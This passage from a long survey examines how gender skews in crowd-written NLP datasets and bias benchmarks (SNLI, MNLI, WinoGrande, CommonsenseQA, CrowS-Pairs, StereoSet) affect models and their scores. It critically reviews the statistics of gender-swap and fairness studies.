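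| BART | SNLI | 61.2% | 74.0% | 34.9 | 31.7 |
| BERT | MNLI | 71.9% | 69.8% | 24.1 | 14.6 |
| RoBERTa | MNLI | 64.4% | 65.1% | 21.9 | 21.0 |
| BART | MNLI | 85.6% | 66.8% | 16.3 | 21.3 |

All six models reacted to the change of gender. BERT trained on SNLI gave the two hypotheses different labels about half the time.

Part of this was a general preference for the word "male". BERT trained on MNLI rated the male hypothesis more likely for 95% of the premises about mostly male jobs, but also for about 60% of those about mostly female jobs. The other two models trained on MNLI showed the same pattern. The difference between 95% and 60% is still evidence of stereotyping, but the average, a *B* of 70%, doesn't show the models' tendency to call nurses and librarians male.

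The result also depended on the wording of the hypotheses. When Sharma and colleagues tried two other sets, with sentences such as "A female profession, nurse, is spoken of", *B* was 48% to 54% on premises from SNLI and MNLI, close to chance, and 56% to 71% on premises from other datasets. The models still reacted to gender in every case, but not consistently in the direction of the stereotype.

The measures may also exaggerate the bias. The nurse's gender is unknown, so the right label for both hypotheses is neutral, but the researchers discarded that label and compared only entailment with contradiction. Suppose a model gives neutral a 98% probability for both hypotheses. For one, it gives entailment 1.5% and contradiction 0.5%, and for the other, the reverse. Without the neutral label, the entailment probabilities become 75% and 25%, so the model would count as strongly biased even though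 it would have labeled both hypotheses correctly.

*Which Spurious Correlations Impact Reasoning in NLI Models?* (Chan, Amini and El-Assady, 2023) describes a model's mistake on an SNLI item. The premise is about a wrestler jumping off the ring to hit "his competitor", and the hypothesis is that two men are wrestling. The label is neutral because the competitor could be a woman, but a RoBERTa model trained on SNLI predicted entailment. This single case doesn't show how common such errors are.

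### Pretraining or the benchmark?

Adding swapped data helped BERT but had mixed effects on RoBERTa and BART. Sharma and colleagues say that RoBERTa and BART improved slightly on most measures. Their tables, which also cover premises from other datasets, show that the two models improved in 12 of 24 comparisons and got worse in the other 12. Accuracy on the original task changed by less than a percentage point for all three models.

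Sharma and colleagues conclude that the bias in RoBERTa and BART comes from pretraining rather than from the inference datasets. This is plausible, but they didn't test it separately. The gender-swapped sentences may have failed to remove the patterns the models had learned from SNLI or MNLI. They could have learned more by measuring how strongly each pretrained model linked jobs to genders before fine-tuning it on inference items.

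Their data also suggest that the choice of benchmark matters. They tested models trained on SNLI and models trained on MNLI on the same 3,800 premises, taken from two other datasets. ΔP was higher after training on SNLI for BERT (42 compared with 31), BART (34 compared with 21) and, narrowly, RoBERTa (27 compared with 25). Each pair started from the same pretrained model, so pretraining can't account for the difference. But SNLI and MNLI differ in more than their treatment of gender, and the difference could also be due to chance, because the researchers apparently trained each model only once.

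#### Equally accurate models

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) show in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that luck can matter a great deal. They pretrained BERT five times on the same text and fine-tuned each model 20 times for each task. The resulting 100 models for each task differed only in the random seed, which sets things like a model's starting values.

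In one task, the models rated how similar two sentences are. D'Amour and colleagues compared the rating for the pair "a woman is walking" and "a doctor is walking" with the rating when "a man" replaced "a woman". They repeated this for many jobs and checked whether the gap between the ratings correlated with the share of women in each job in the United States. In the other task, the models had to work out whom a pronoun refers to.

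| Task | Accuracy | Correlation of the model's gender gap with the share of women in a job |
|---|---|---|
| rating similarity | 0.87 to 0.90 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| resolving pronouns | 0.960 to 0.965 | 0.26 to 0.51 |

Accuracy in the first row is the correlation with people's ratings. Models with almost the same accuracy relied on gender to very different degrees, and more accurate models didn't clearly rely on it more or less. The pretraining seed also mattered, since fine-tuned versions of the same pretrained model tended to resemble one another, especially in the pronoun task.

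D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification, meaning that the training data and procedure allow many solutions that work equally well on ordinary test items. This weakens the last step of the argument about skewed data, because a model may hardly use a gender cue even if the cue would help it fit its training data. It also means that differences of a few points between the models in Sharma and colleagues' study may be weak evidence about BERT, RoBERTa or BART in general.

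### Fairy tales with the genders swapped

*Will the Prince Get True Love's Kiss?* (Chance, Yin and colleagues, 2023) compared original and swapped text in both training and testing. It used FairytaleQA, a set of 10,580 questions about 278 fairy tales. Education experts, not crowd workers, wrote the questions, and the stereotypes come mostly from the tales themselves, so the experiment is only an analogy for crowd-written text.

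The researchers used a fixed list of word pairs, such as "prince" and "princess", to swap gendered words in the stories, questions and answers, but kept the characters' names. They then fine-tuned T5 and BART on the original training data, the swapped data, or half of each. The scores below measure how much a model's answers overlap with the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Trained on | Original test | Swapped test |
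|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | original | 65.3 | 64.4 |
| T5 | swapped | 64.6 | 64.8 |
| T5 | half of each | 65.0 | 65.1 |
| BART | original | 59.1 | 59.7 |
| BART | swapped | 60.3 | 60.0 |
| BART | half of each | 60.4 | 59.0 |

T5 did slightly better on whichever version it had trained on, which is consistent with the argument. BART did the opposite. The test set has only 1,007 questions and few of the changes were statistically significant, so these differences may be noise.

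T5 lost up to 2.6 points on gender-swapped test sets made with the help of a language model, but this method also altered words unrelated to gender. Chance and colleagues examined the answers that changed most and found that very few were explicitly biased and some had become nonsense.

Even a reliable drop in performance wouldn't identify its cause. T5 and BART could have learned from pretraining that princes do the rescuing. The swap also keeps the names, so a story may call Cinderella "he", an odd pairing that could lower performance regardless of what the model has learned about gender roles.

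### WinoGrande's gender score

Sakaguchi and colleagues trained RoBERTa on WinoGrande and tested it on Winogender, whose sentences ask whether a pronoun refers to someone with a given occupation. A "gotcha" sentence is one in which the pronoun's gender is the minority in the correct person's job, such as "she" for a mechanic. The gender score compares accuracy on the other sentences with accuracy on the gotchas:

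$$\Delta F = \text{Acc}(\text{female, not gotcha}) - \text{Acc}(\text{female, gotcha})$$

$$\Delta M = \text{Acc}(\text{male, not gotcha}) - \text{Acc}(\text{male, gotcha})$$

A large positive value means the model does worse when the pronoun goes against the stereotype, and zero means no difference. For comparison, Sakaguchi and colleagues also trained RoBERTa on DPR, a set of 1,886 similar problems written by 30 undergraduates.

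| Trained on | "She", not gotcha | "She", gotcha | ΔF | "He", not gotcha | "He", gotcha | ΔM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 97.5% | 96.7% | 0.8 | 96.7% | 97.5% | −0.8 |
| DPR | 98.3% | 96.7% | 1.6 | 96.7% | 95.8% | 0.9 |

Both models did far better than three older systems, whose gaps were as large as 28 points. Sakaguchi and colleagues point out that the gap was smaller after training on WinoGrande than after training on DPR. But the percentages are consistent with groups of 120 sentences, where one sentence is about 0.8 points. If so, ΔF differs between the two models by only one sentence, and different random seeds could easily reverse the difference.

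A low score doesn't show that WinoGrande is balanced, because it measures only one kind of behavior in a trained model. Most of RoBERTa's associations between jobs and pronouns probably come from pretraining, so WinoGrande could have a large representation gap or strong gendered associations without affecting how well the model matches "she" to a mechanic. WinoGrande's items about people were also meant to involve two people of the same gender, which gives a model little opportunity to learn that gender identifies the right person. DPR wasn't designed that way, yet training on it gave almost the same result.

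### Newer models

More recent models still associate everyday things with a gender, even when those things have nothing to do with the person in question. In *Guilt by Association*, Chen, West and Gonen (2026) studied this as a case of semantic leakage, in which an irrelevant word in a prompt influences a model's answer. For example, a model told that a man likes yellow may guess that he drives a school bus.

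One study tested nine models: two versions each of Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, plus Gemini 2.5 Flash. The prompts contained 124 things stereotypically associated with one gender, such as a cosmetics store or a hardware store. In some prompts the person used the thing ("Someone shopped at a cosmetics store"), while in others the person was only near it ("Someone walked past a cosmetics store"). The models had to guess the person's gender.

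When the person was near something stereotypically female but not using it, the models answered "female" 34.8% of the time, compared with 14.2% for a neutral prompt such as "Someone was walking down the street". Across all the stereotypically male and female things, the shift toward the stereotype was 73% as large when the person was only near them as when the person used them.

Chen and colleagues also measured which pronoun the four base models, which hadn't yet had instruction tuning, predicted next. Describing someone as walking past something gender-stereotyped multiplied the odds of the matching pronoun by about 1.9 on average, and describing them as using it multiplied the odds by about 2.2. Instruction tuning therefore can't be the only source of these associations.

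The study doesn't trace the associations to any particular training data. It used short artificial prompts, and its newest model dates from 2025, so it doesn't show how the leading models of late 2026 behave. The study is still relevant to crowd-written items because a kitchen in a story could affect a model's output even if the woman in the story never enters it.

Other recent work also finds gender skews that fine-tuning on a benchmark wouldn't explain. *Seq vs Seq* (2025) compares two types of model pretrained on the same text: those that fill in missing words and those that predict the next word. Both types favored male pronouns in sentences about occupations, but the gap-filling models used neutral pronouns much more often. Larger models of both types tended to use more female pronouns. So a model's pronoun use depends on its size and how it was trained, as well as on its training text.

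Fine-tuning can change such habits, but not always as intended. *Adapting Psycholinguistic Research for LLMs* (2025) examines versions of GPT-2 that other researchers had fine-tuned on text in which "they" replaced "he" and "she". These models strongly favored singular "they", even for people whose gender was clear from the sentence. But after a gender-neutral description of people, the models were still most likely to use masculine words to refer back to them. GPT-2 is from 2019, and the text was rewritten to be neutral rather than skewed, but the result suggests that fine-tuning can change the pronouns it targets without removing related associations.

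### Benchmark items in recent training data

Training splits of benchmarks still end up in the data for general language models, for example through FLAN, a large collection of public datasets rephrased as instructions. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), an openly licensed training corpus, includes many FLAN tasks, among them e-SNLI (SNLI with written explanations) and StrategyQA (crowd-written yes/no questions).

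Developers often add such material before the instruction-tuning stage. In mid-training, a model that has finished most of its pretraining learns from a smaller set of higher-quality text. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes the mid-training data of OLMo 2, an open model. The mix includes about 17 billion tokens (short pieces of text) from FLAN and the training part of GSM8K. The developers removed FLAN items that belonged to benchmarks used for evaluation, including those benchmarks' training items. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) also uses FLAN as the instruction data in its mid-training experiments.

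These documents cover open models and datasets, not the training data of the leading commercial models. They show that a model can now train on crowd-written items well before anyone fine-tunes it for a particular task, which makes it harder to tell whether a bias comes from pretraining or from a benchmark. Some of a base model's gender associations may therefore come from SNLI.

That contribution could be tiny. Matton and colleagues' models were trained on the same 2,000 biographies up to six times, and almost all of the biographies contained the planted link. Any one benchmark, by contrast, is a small fraction of a training mix with billions of tokens. To measure the effect, developers could train a model twice on the same mix, once with the crowd-written tasks as they are and once with their genders balanced, and repeat both runs with several random seeds.

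## What a skewed test set does to a score

A skewed benchmark can distort the score of a model that never trained on it. If few of the items are about women, mistakes on those items hardly lower the average, and the sample is too small to measure the model's accuracy on them precisely. A model can also gain points by following a stereotype that happens to match the labels. But a shortage of women in a test doesn't mean that models answer questions about women less accurately, and the main study of this, by Gor and colleagues, found little evidence that they do. Newer experiments that swap the gender in existing items show that some models change their answers, to very different degrees.

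### Errors that hardly count

In CommonsenseQA, Kraft and colleagues found 179 questions with male words and 49 with female words. Suppose that no question has both, and that a model answers 90% of the male questions and 70% of the female ones correctly (both figures are invented). Its score on the 228 questions is then:

$$\frac{179 \times 0.9 + 49 \times 0.7}{228} = 0.857$$

If the two groups counted equally, the score would be 80%, so the skew adds 5.7 points. The general rule is:

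$$\text{pooled score} - \text{equal-weight score} = \left(\tfrac{1}{2} - w\right)(a_m - a_w)$$

Here *w* is the share of the questions that are about women (21.5%), and *a*ₘ and *a*w are the model's accuracies on the questions about men and women. If the accuracies are the same, even an extreme skew leaves the score unchanged. With a gap of 5 points instead of 20, the skew would add only 1.4 points. The effect on the full CommonsenseQA score is even smaller because most of its questions have no gendered words.

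The weights also affect what developers gain from an improvement. Ten more points of accuracy on the questions about women would raise the pooled score by 2.1 points, while the same improvement on the questions about men would raise it by 7.9. Kraft and colleagues worry that such benchmarks encourage developers to serve the groups that are already well represented. The worry is reasonable if the two sets of questions require different improvements, such as knowledge of different people. It matters less for skills like arithmetic, where a better model would probably improve on both sets.

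### Too few items to measure

Even someone who reports the two accuracies separately has only 49 questions to go on for women. The 95% margin of error for the female figure is:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{49}} = 0.128$$

The model's accuracy on questions of this kind about women could plausibly be from 57% to 83%, a margin of 13 points either way. For men the margin is 4.4 points. The margin for the gap between the two accuracies is nearly 14 points, so a gap of 20 points is unlikely to be due to chance, but a gap of 10 could easily be. Reducing the margin for women to 5 points would take about 320 questions about women.

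Giving both groups equal weight corrects the average, but it makes the overall score depend more on the 49 questions in the smaller group, which raises the score's margin of error from 4.4 points to 6.8.

### Points for following a stereotype

A test with equal numbers of men and women can still reward stereotyping if the labels follow the stereotype. Suppose a model can work out 60 answers on a test of 100 two-choice questions and has to guess the other 40. Random guessing would get about 20 of those right, for a score of about 80. If the model instead guesses according to a stereotype that matches 30 of the 40 labels, it scores 90. If the stereotype matches only 20 of them, it scores 80, no better than random guessing, and if it matches 10, it scores 70. Other artifacts that reveal the label cause the same problem, but here the clue is a social stereotype.

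In the attorney and paralegal experiment by Matton and colleagues, models trained on skewed data did better than those trained on balanced data only when the test set had the same skew, so anyone who had only that test set would have picked the wrong models.

Models can also learn to rely on stereotypes during pretraining. In *Rewriting History* (2025), models were more accurate on sentences that fit stereotypes about jobs than on those that contradict them. When the researchers swapped the pronouns in training documents that mention stereotyped professions, the gap shrank for both model sizes they tried. A test with more stereotypical than counter-stereotypical sentences would therefore give the original models higher scores than a balanced test would.

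### Accuracy on questions about women and men

Gor and colleagues also checked whether the shortage of women in their four question-answering datasets comes with lower accuracy. For each dataset, they measured the exact-match accuracy of one of the best systems of the time (all four used BERT).

They began with a chi-squared test, which checks whether two things, such as gender and correctness, are statistically independent. Because they tested gender, nationality and profession in each dataset, they required a p-value below 0.0167 instead of 0.05. Nationality had no significant link to accuracy anywhere. Profession had one in every dataset except SQuAD. Gender had one only in Natural Questions:

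| People in the question | Correct | Incorrect | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| men only | 433 | 177 | 71.0% |
| women only | 161 | 35 | 82.1% |
| both | 9 | 29 | 23.7% |

The system scored 11 points higher on questions about women than on questions about men. It did worst on questions that involved both, perhaps because many of these are ambiguous. For example, one asks who says "that which we call a rose", and the accepted answers are Juliet and William Shakespeare.

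#### Separating gender from topic

Questions about women and men differ in other ways, so Gor and colleagues used logistic regression to estimate the effect of each feature with the others held constant. If *p* is the probability that the system answers correctly, the model is:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2 + \dots$$

Each *x* is a feature of the question, such as whether it involves a woman or a scientist. Other features capture how easy the question is, such as whether its wording resembles the sentence with the answer. The table gives some of the results for Natural Questions. Each feature multiplies the odds of a correct answer by *e* raised to the power of its coefficient.

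| Feature | Coefficient | Odds multiplied by | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| involves a woman | +0.427 | 1.53 | 0.38 |
| involves a man | −0.126 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| involves someone in science or technology | −0.715 | 0.49 | 0.067 |
| people appear more than twice in the training data | +0.353 | 1.42 | 0.048 |
| asks "who" | +0.773 | 2.17 | 0.006 |
| twice as many people | −0.678 | 0.51 | 0.048 |
| twice as many accepted answers | −1.893 | 0.15 | below 0.001 |

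Neither gender feature was significant. The strongest demographic effects were for professions. For instance, the systems for Natural Questions and Quizbowl did poorly on questions about scientists, but the one for TriviaQA didn't.

These estimates are imprecise, with a 95% range for the "woman" feature of 0.6 to 4 times the odds. Gor and colleagues don't report a direct comparison of women with men, but the two coefficients together imply that the odds of a correct answer were about 1.7 times as high for a woman as for a man, not much less than the 1.9 in the raw counts. So the regression doesn't show that the women's advantage vanishes once profession is accounted for, and nothing in these data points to lower accuracy for women.

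#### What the averages can hide

Gor and colleagues still warn against treating the problem as solved, because gender and profession are related. They attribute the higher accuracy for women partly to the dataset's many questions about entertainment, and say that it reveals little about women scientists. Overall figures can even point the wrong way, which statisticians call Simpson's paradox. Here is an invented example:

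| Field | Questions about women | Correct | Questions about men | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| entertainment | 80 | 70 (87.5%) | 50 | 45 (90%) |
| science | 20 | 10 (50%) | 50 | 30 (60%) |
| both fields | 100 | 80 (80%) | 100 | 75 (75%) |

This system scores lower on women than on men within each field but higher on women overall, because most of the women in the test set are entertainers, and entertainers are easier for the system.

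The null results are also stronger evidence for some of the four datasets than for others. TriviaQA has about 930 development questions that involve a woman, so an accuracy gap of much more than six points would probably have shown up. SQuAD has only about 59, so the margin of error for accuracy on those questions alone is 10 points or more. SQuAD is also the only one of the four whose questions came from crowd workers. The study is therefore good evidence against assuming that a skewed dataset means lower accuracy on questions involving women, but weak evidence about crowd-written questions.

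In Quizbowl, the odds of a correct answer were nearly seven times as high if the people in the question appeared more than twice in the training data. This hints that questions about a woman could be harder to answer if the training questions never mention her, and the same goes for an equally obscure man.

### Changing only the gender

Gor and colleagues suggested that future work use a stricter test, swapping the people in a question for people from other groups. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 take the simpler approach of changing the pronouns or other gender cues. This keeps the topic fixed, so if a model's answers change consistently, it is reacting to gender.

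Gender-swapping studies don't measure the disparity in the original dataset, because swapping removes it. A hundred questions about men become a hundred about men and a hundred about women, and starting with a hundred questions about women would give the same split. Estimating how far gender itself distorts a score requires two quantities from the pooled-score formula. These are the share *w*, which comes from counting the original items, and an accuracy gap that doesn't depend on topic, which comes from swapping.

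#### Arithmetic problems

Shan, Diana and Zhou (2025), in *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)*, took 100 GSM8K problems that contained exactly one name. They replaced the name with each of 11 sets of pronouns: "he", "she", "they" and eight newer sets such as "xe" and "ze". They gave the resulting 1,100 problems to 22 models, the newest from May 2025, and checked the final answers. Their measure of equal performance is:

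$$\text{PE} = \frac{1}{1 + \sigma/\mu}$$

Here *μ* is the model's average accuracy across the 11 sets and *σ* is the standard deviation, which measures how much the accuracy varies between them. A PE of 1 means no variation. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

| Model | Average accuracy | PE | Standard deviation, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 92% | 0.99 | 0.9 |
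| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 0.97 | 2.6 |
| GPT-4o | 80% | 0.96 | 3.3 |
| Llama 2 | 14% | 0.81 | 3.3 |
| GPT-2 | 2% | 0.53 | 1.8 |

Accuracy hardly depended on the pronoun. The low PE of the weakest models comes mostly from dividing by a tiny average, since GPT-2's accuracy varied by fewer points than GPT-4o's. Shan and colleagues also think the differences among the weak models are probably noise.

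Some individual answers did change when the pronouns changed. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved more than 80 of the problems with every set of pronouns, but a few models solved certain problems with "he" and not "she", or the reverse. Several strong models solved some problems with "he", "she" or "they" but with none of the newer pronouns. The models' output was partly random, so an answer could have changed even if the pronouns had stayed the same.

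The newer pronouns sometimes made the problem confusing. In one version, Jack buys books, and then "vi sells vir back". The substitution seems to have replaced both "he" and "them", which referred to the books. Much of DeepSeek R1's answer was about whether "vi" was a person, a pronoun or a typo. The researchers left this model out of the main comparison because it often failed to follow instructions.

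If scores on "he" and "she" questions differed by 3 points, a skew like CommonsenseQA's would change the pooled score by less than one point.

#### Medical questions

In *MEDEQUALQA*, Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2025) looked at a model's reasoning as well as its answers. They started with 2,000 medical questions and used three versions of each, which were the original, one with the gender swapped and one with "they". Physicians had marked the decisive symptoms and conditions in each question, about 12 on average, and the researchers also made copies that each left out one of these. They gave all the resulting items, about 23,000 per version, to one model, GPT-4.1.

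The researchers then measured how similar in meaning the model's explanations were, on a scale where 1 means practically identical. The average similarity was 0.844 between the original and gender-swapped versions, and 0.847 and 0.856 for the two comparisons with "they". About 5% of the pairs in each comparison scored below roughly 0.73 to 0.75. In most of the low-scoring pairs they read, the explanations emphasized different findings or presented the reasoning in a different order.

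It is hard to tell how much of this the pronouns caused. A model rarely words an explanation the same way twice, and the researchers didn't report how similar two explanations of the same unchanged question would be. The instructions for the gender swap also covered titles and nouns such as "man" and "girl", so the pronouns weren't the only change.

Ghosh and colleagues emphasize that the reasoning can shift while the diagnosis stays the same, but they don't report how often the answer changed. The answer changed in three of the four examples they print. For a child with breathing trouble, the model chose an asthma drug in the gender-swapped version and an examination of the airways in the version with "they".

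These three examples may not be fair comparisons, though. In each, one explanation cites a clinical finding that the other doesn't. The explanation for the "they" version described an X-ray that suggested an inhaled object, while the one for the gender-swapped version described the X-ray as "not shown". The two texts may have had different details removed, in which case there was a good medical reason for the answers to differ.

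In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) directly measured changes in models' recommendations and compared the recommendations with physicians' decisions. They took cases from four existing sets of clinical questions and used GPT-4o to swap the patient's gender, remove it, or make the tone more emotional or more uncertain. Before making the gender changes, they left out cases in which gender was medically relevant. Five models decided whether the patient could manage at home, needed to see someone in person, or needed a test or referral. The correct answer was the majority decision of three physicians on the original case.

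| Model | Loss of accuracy after a change |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | more than 12 points for every type of change |
| MedGemma-27B | at most 3.6 points for any type of change |

The other three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B) lost more accuracy from changes of tone than from changes of gender. DeepSeek's accuracy fell sharply whatever the change, so part of the drop may have come from the rewriting itself. When Gourabathina and colleagues kept only the cases where the physicians' majority decision stayed the same, DeepSeek still lost 14.2 points on average, but that figure combines the changes of gender and tone. The swaps went in both directions, so the results don't show whether women or men got worse recommendations.

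#### Moral judgments

The clearest difference between women and men comes from Fernandes, Santos and Vaz-de-Melo (2026), in *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs*. They took 550 sentences from ETHICS, a dataset of moral judgments, half labeled "fair" and half "unfair". A fair example is "I deserve a raise from my company because I work hard." They wrote 27 versions of each sentence with different pronouns, names and descriptions such as "as a woman", and asked nine models to rate each version 1 (fair) or 0 (unfair). The models gave no explanation, so the study measures only their verdicts.

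Grok 4 Fast Reasoning was the most accurate model, at 76.0% overall. It got 76.6% of the sentences about women right and 74.6% of those about men, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.06). But it called sentences about men fair 9.3 percentage points less often than those about women. The other eight models also called sentences about men fair less often, by 2.4 to 14.0 points. Seven of those eight also favored non-binary people over men, by about 10 to 30 points.

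Part of this may come from the wording. "I, as a man, deserve a raise" could mean that being a man is one of the reasons, which would make the claim less fair. Fernandes and colleagues combine such sentences with plain "he" and "she" sentences in their main gender figures, so those figures don't isolate the effect of a pronoun.

Overall accuracy hid most of the difference because the labels were balanced. The published figures imply that Grok's accuracy was about 11 points higher on fair sentences about women than on fair sentences about men, and about 7 points lower on unfair ones. These differences would no longer cancel out if the labels were correlated with gender. For example, a test could have equally many sentences about women and men, but with three quarters of those about women fair and three quarters of those about men unfair. Even if its judgment of each sentence stayed the same,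 Grok would score nearly 5 points higher on this test than on one with the opposite pattern.

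## Bias tests that the crowd wrote

Bias tests contain stereotypes on purpose, so the question is whether the distribution of those stereotypes distorts the score. Crowd workers wrote two of the best-known tests, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet. Their rankings of models by bias match only weakly, probably in part because the tests cover different kinds of gender stereotype. Tests written by researchers have fewer faulty items, but small changes in wording can alter their results too.

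### Writing stereotypes to order

For *CrowS-Pairs*, Nangia, Vania and colleagues (2020) paid American crowd workers at least $15 an hour to write pairs of sentences. The first sentence had to express or violate a stereotype about a group historically disadvantaged in the United States. The worker then copied the sentence and changed only the words needed to make it about an advantaged group. In one pair, the first sentence describes a discovery "you wouldn't expect from a female astrophysicist", and the second has "male" instead of "female".

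Five other workers checked each pair. Nangia and colleagues kept it if at least three of the six people, counting the writer, agreed that it was valid and that only the group had changed. This left 1,508 of the 2,000 pairs, of which 262 are about gender or gender identity. The instructions seem to have influenced what people wrote, since the name Jamal, which was in a sample sentence, appears 17 times in the dataset.

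For the other test, *StereoSet*, Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy (2020) gave each worker a term to write about. The 40 gender terms include 20 male ones, such as "grandfather", and 20 female ones, such as "schoolgirl", so the assignment itself created no representation gap. In one version of the task, the worker wrote a word that fits a stereotype, a word that goes against it and an unrelated word, then a sentence with a blank that the first two could fill. For example, the options for "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys" are "soft", "determined" and "fish". In the other version, the worker wrote a sentence containing the term and three sentences that might come next. About 2,000 of the 16,995 items are about gender.

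CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet both measure how often a model gives the more stereotypical option a higher probability than the alternative, and both treat 50% as ideal. The two options in a CrowS-Pairs item make the same claim about different groups, whereas StereoSet varies the claim about a single group. As Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021) explain in *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, a StereoSet item can therefore test whether a model associates mothers with being caring more than with being mean, which is hardly harmful, but not whether it associates caring with mothers more than with fathers.

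### What CrowS-Pairs can reveal about women and men

In a CrowS-Pairs item that compares women with men, the first sentence is supposed to be about women, and it is usually labeled the more stereotypical one. Counting words in the finished pairs wouldn't reveal this link between gender and label, because each claim appears once with each gender. The instructions created the link, so the dataset can't show whether crowd workers portray women unfavorably when nobody asks them to.

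The link can also distort a model's score. Across all types of bias, 1,290 pairs begin with a stereotype about the disadvantaged group and 218 with a violation of one. A model that always preferred the sentence about the disadvantaged group, regardless of its content, would score 85.5%, while one that always preferred the other sentence would score 14.5%.

Nangia and colleagues' scoring method removes one source of such preferences. Take the sentences "Shane lifted the lumber and swung his ax" and "Jenny lifted the lumber and swung her ax". A model might find the first more likely simply because "Shane" and "his" are more common in its training data. So the method scores only the words that the two sentences share:

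$$\text{score}(S) = \sum_i \log P(u_i \mid U_{\setminus u_i}, M)$$

Here *U* is the set of shared words, *M* is the set of words that differ, and *u*ᵢ is the shared word that the model has to predict from all the other words. Blodgett and colleagues point out that the method hides any general preference for male pronouns. A model that wrote "he" four times as often as "she" could still get a perfect 50%.

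Other general preferences may remain, since almost any sentence could be easier for a model to predict when it is about one of the groups. Giving the two kinds of pair equal weight should cancel most of this effect, because such a preference raises the score on one kind and lowers it on the other. The last column of the table shows the published results for all types of bias, reweighted in this way.

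| Model | Pairs that begin with a stereotype | Pairs that begin with a violation | Published score | Score with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 61.1% | 56.9% | 60.5% | 59.0% |
| RoBERTa | 66.3% | 51.4% | 64.1% | 58.9% |
| ALBERT | 67.7% | 63.3% | 67.0% | 65.5% |

RoBERTa looks more biased than BERT in the published scores, but not when pairs that express a stereotype and pairs that violate one are weighted equally. The scores on the pairs that violate a stereotype have a margin of error of more than six points, so this doesn't establish that the two models are equally biased. Nangia and colleagues don't publish separate scores for the two kinds of gender pairs. On all 262 gender pairs, BERT scored 58.0%, RoBERTa 57.3% and ALBERT 64.9%, each with a margin of about six points.

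A high score on the gender pairs is some evidence that a model assigns higher probability to unfavorable claims about women than to the same claims about men, but it doesn't show that the model stereotypes women more than men. That comparison would also require pairs based on stereotypes about men, which can enter CrowS-Pairs only indirectly, through sentences in which a woman violates a stereotype about women.

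### One model, two formats

In StereoSet, a model's preference for negative text could be mistaken for social bias. Nadeem and colleagues used a program to classify the tone of the items and found that 41% of the stereotypes were negative, compared with 33% of the alternatives. They then scored a hypothetical model that always picks the more negative option, regardless of the group. Across all four domains (gender, profession, race and religion), it would choose the stereotype as the next sentence 65% of the time.

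The problem is smaller for gender. The table shows how often each model preferred the stereotype on the gender items in the test set.

| Model | Choosing the next sentence | Filling in a blank |
|---|---|---|
| always picks the more negative option | 57.6% | 47.2% |
| GPT-2 | 49.6% | 62.7% |
| BERT (base) | 56.3% | 61.2% |
| RoBERTa (base) | 46.0% | 53.5% |

GPT-2 looks unbiased in one format and slightly more biased than BERT in the other. GPT-2 did poorly at choosing the next sentence, so Nadeem and colleagues added a component for that task and trained it on Wikipedia. They did the same for RoBERTa, whereas BERT already had one. Some of the gap between the formats may come from these added components rather than from the formats themselves.

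### Faulty items

Blodgett and colleagues listed pitfalls in four bias tests, then looked for these pitfalls in a random sample of 100 pairs from each test, except Winogender, where they checked all 120 pairs. WinoBias and Winogender both test whether a system links pronouns to stereotypical occupations.

| Test | Writers | Pairs with no pitfall | Pairs with no pitfall or only basic errors |
|---|---|---|---|
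| StereoSet, filling in a blank | crowd workers | 6% | 10% |
| StereoSet, choosing the next sentence | crowd workers | 0% | 9% |
| CrowS-Pairs | crowd workers | 3% | 7% |
| WinoBias, items that need general knowledge | researchers | 22% | 28% |
| WinoBias, items that need only grammar | researchers | 38% | 48% |
| Winogender | researchers | 58% | 59% |

Basic errors include misspellings, missing words, wrong labels and sentences that differ in more than one respect. Correcting them would rescue few of the crowd-written pairs, because most have deeper problems:

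- **The groups aren't comparable.** One CrowS-Pairs item contrasts women with house burglars, in a claim about who has murdered people with their bare hands.
- **There is no meaningful stereotype.** The paper's title comes from a StereoSet item that is supposed to be about race but begins with a remark about liking Norwegian salmon.
- **One version makes no sense.** If a sentence says that Vince had very little money because he was poor, changing "poor" to "rich" produces a contradiction.
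- **One wording is much more common.** A construction worker's wheelbarrow is more likely to get stuck in gravel than a construction worker's wheelchair, whatever a model has learned about disability.
- **The alternative is also undesirable.** Some sentences written to oppose a stereotype are offensive themselves, so a model shouldn't give them equal probability.

Blodgett and colleagues also question the 50% target, since nobody designed the mix of pairs so that an unbiased model would score 50%. Scores on both crowd-written tests weight every pair equally, however harmful or trivial its stereotype.

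Crowd workers were much less critical of CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet than Blodgett and colleagues were. Nangia and colleagues had five workers judge each of 100 items from each test, and a majority accepted 80% of the CrowS-Pairs items and 62% of the StereoSet items. The workers only had to say whether the pair expressed a stereotype and which sentence was worse, while Blodgett and colleagues had a long list of possible faults. Some of those faults may hardly affect a model's score, and Blodgett and colleagues didn't measure how much the scores would change without them.

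### Different kinds of gender stereotype

Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, repaired the items before checking whether the two tests agree. They started with 462 gender items, 252 from the fill-in-the-blank part of StereoSet and 210 from CrowS-Pairs. Without knowing which test each item came from, an expert removed the unclear ones and edited the rest so that the two sentences in each pair differed only in gender. For example, a StereoSet item that offered "nurturing" or "masculine" to describe somebody's mother became two pairs, one comparing a nurturing mother with a nurturing father and the other a masculine father with a masculine mother. The edited set has 410 sentence pairs.

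The expert then reviewed all 410 and assigned each to one of four categories based on social psychology. The last column shows how similarly the two tests ranked the models within each category, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Kind of stereotype | Share of StereoSet items | Share of CrowS-Pairs items | Correlation between the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| personality traits, such as lacking confidence | 22.9% | 7.0% | 0.79 |
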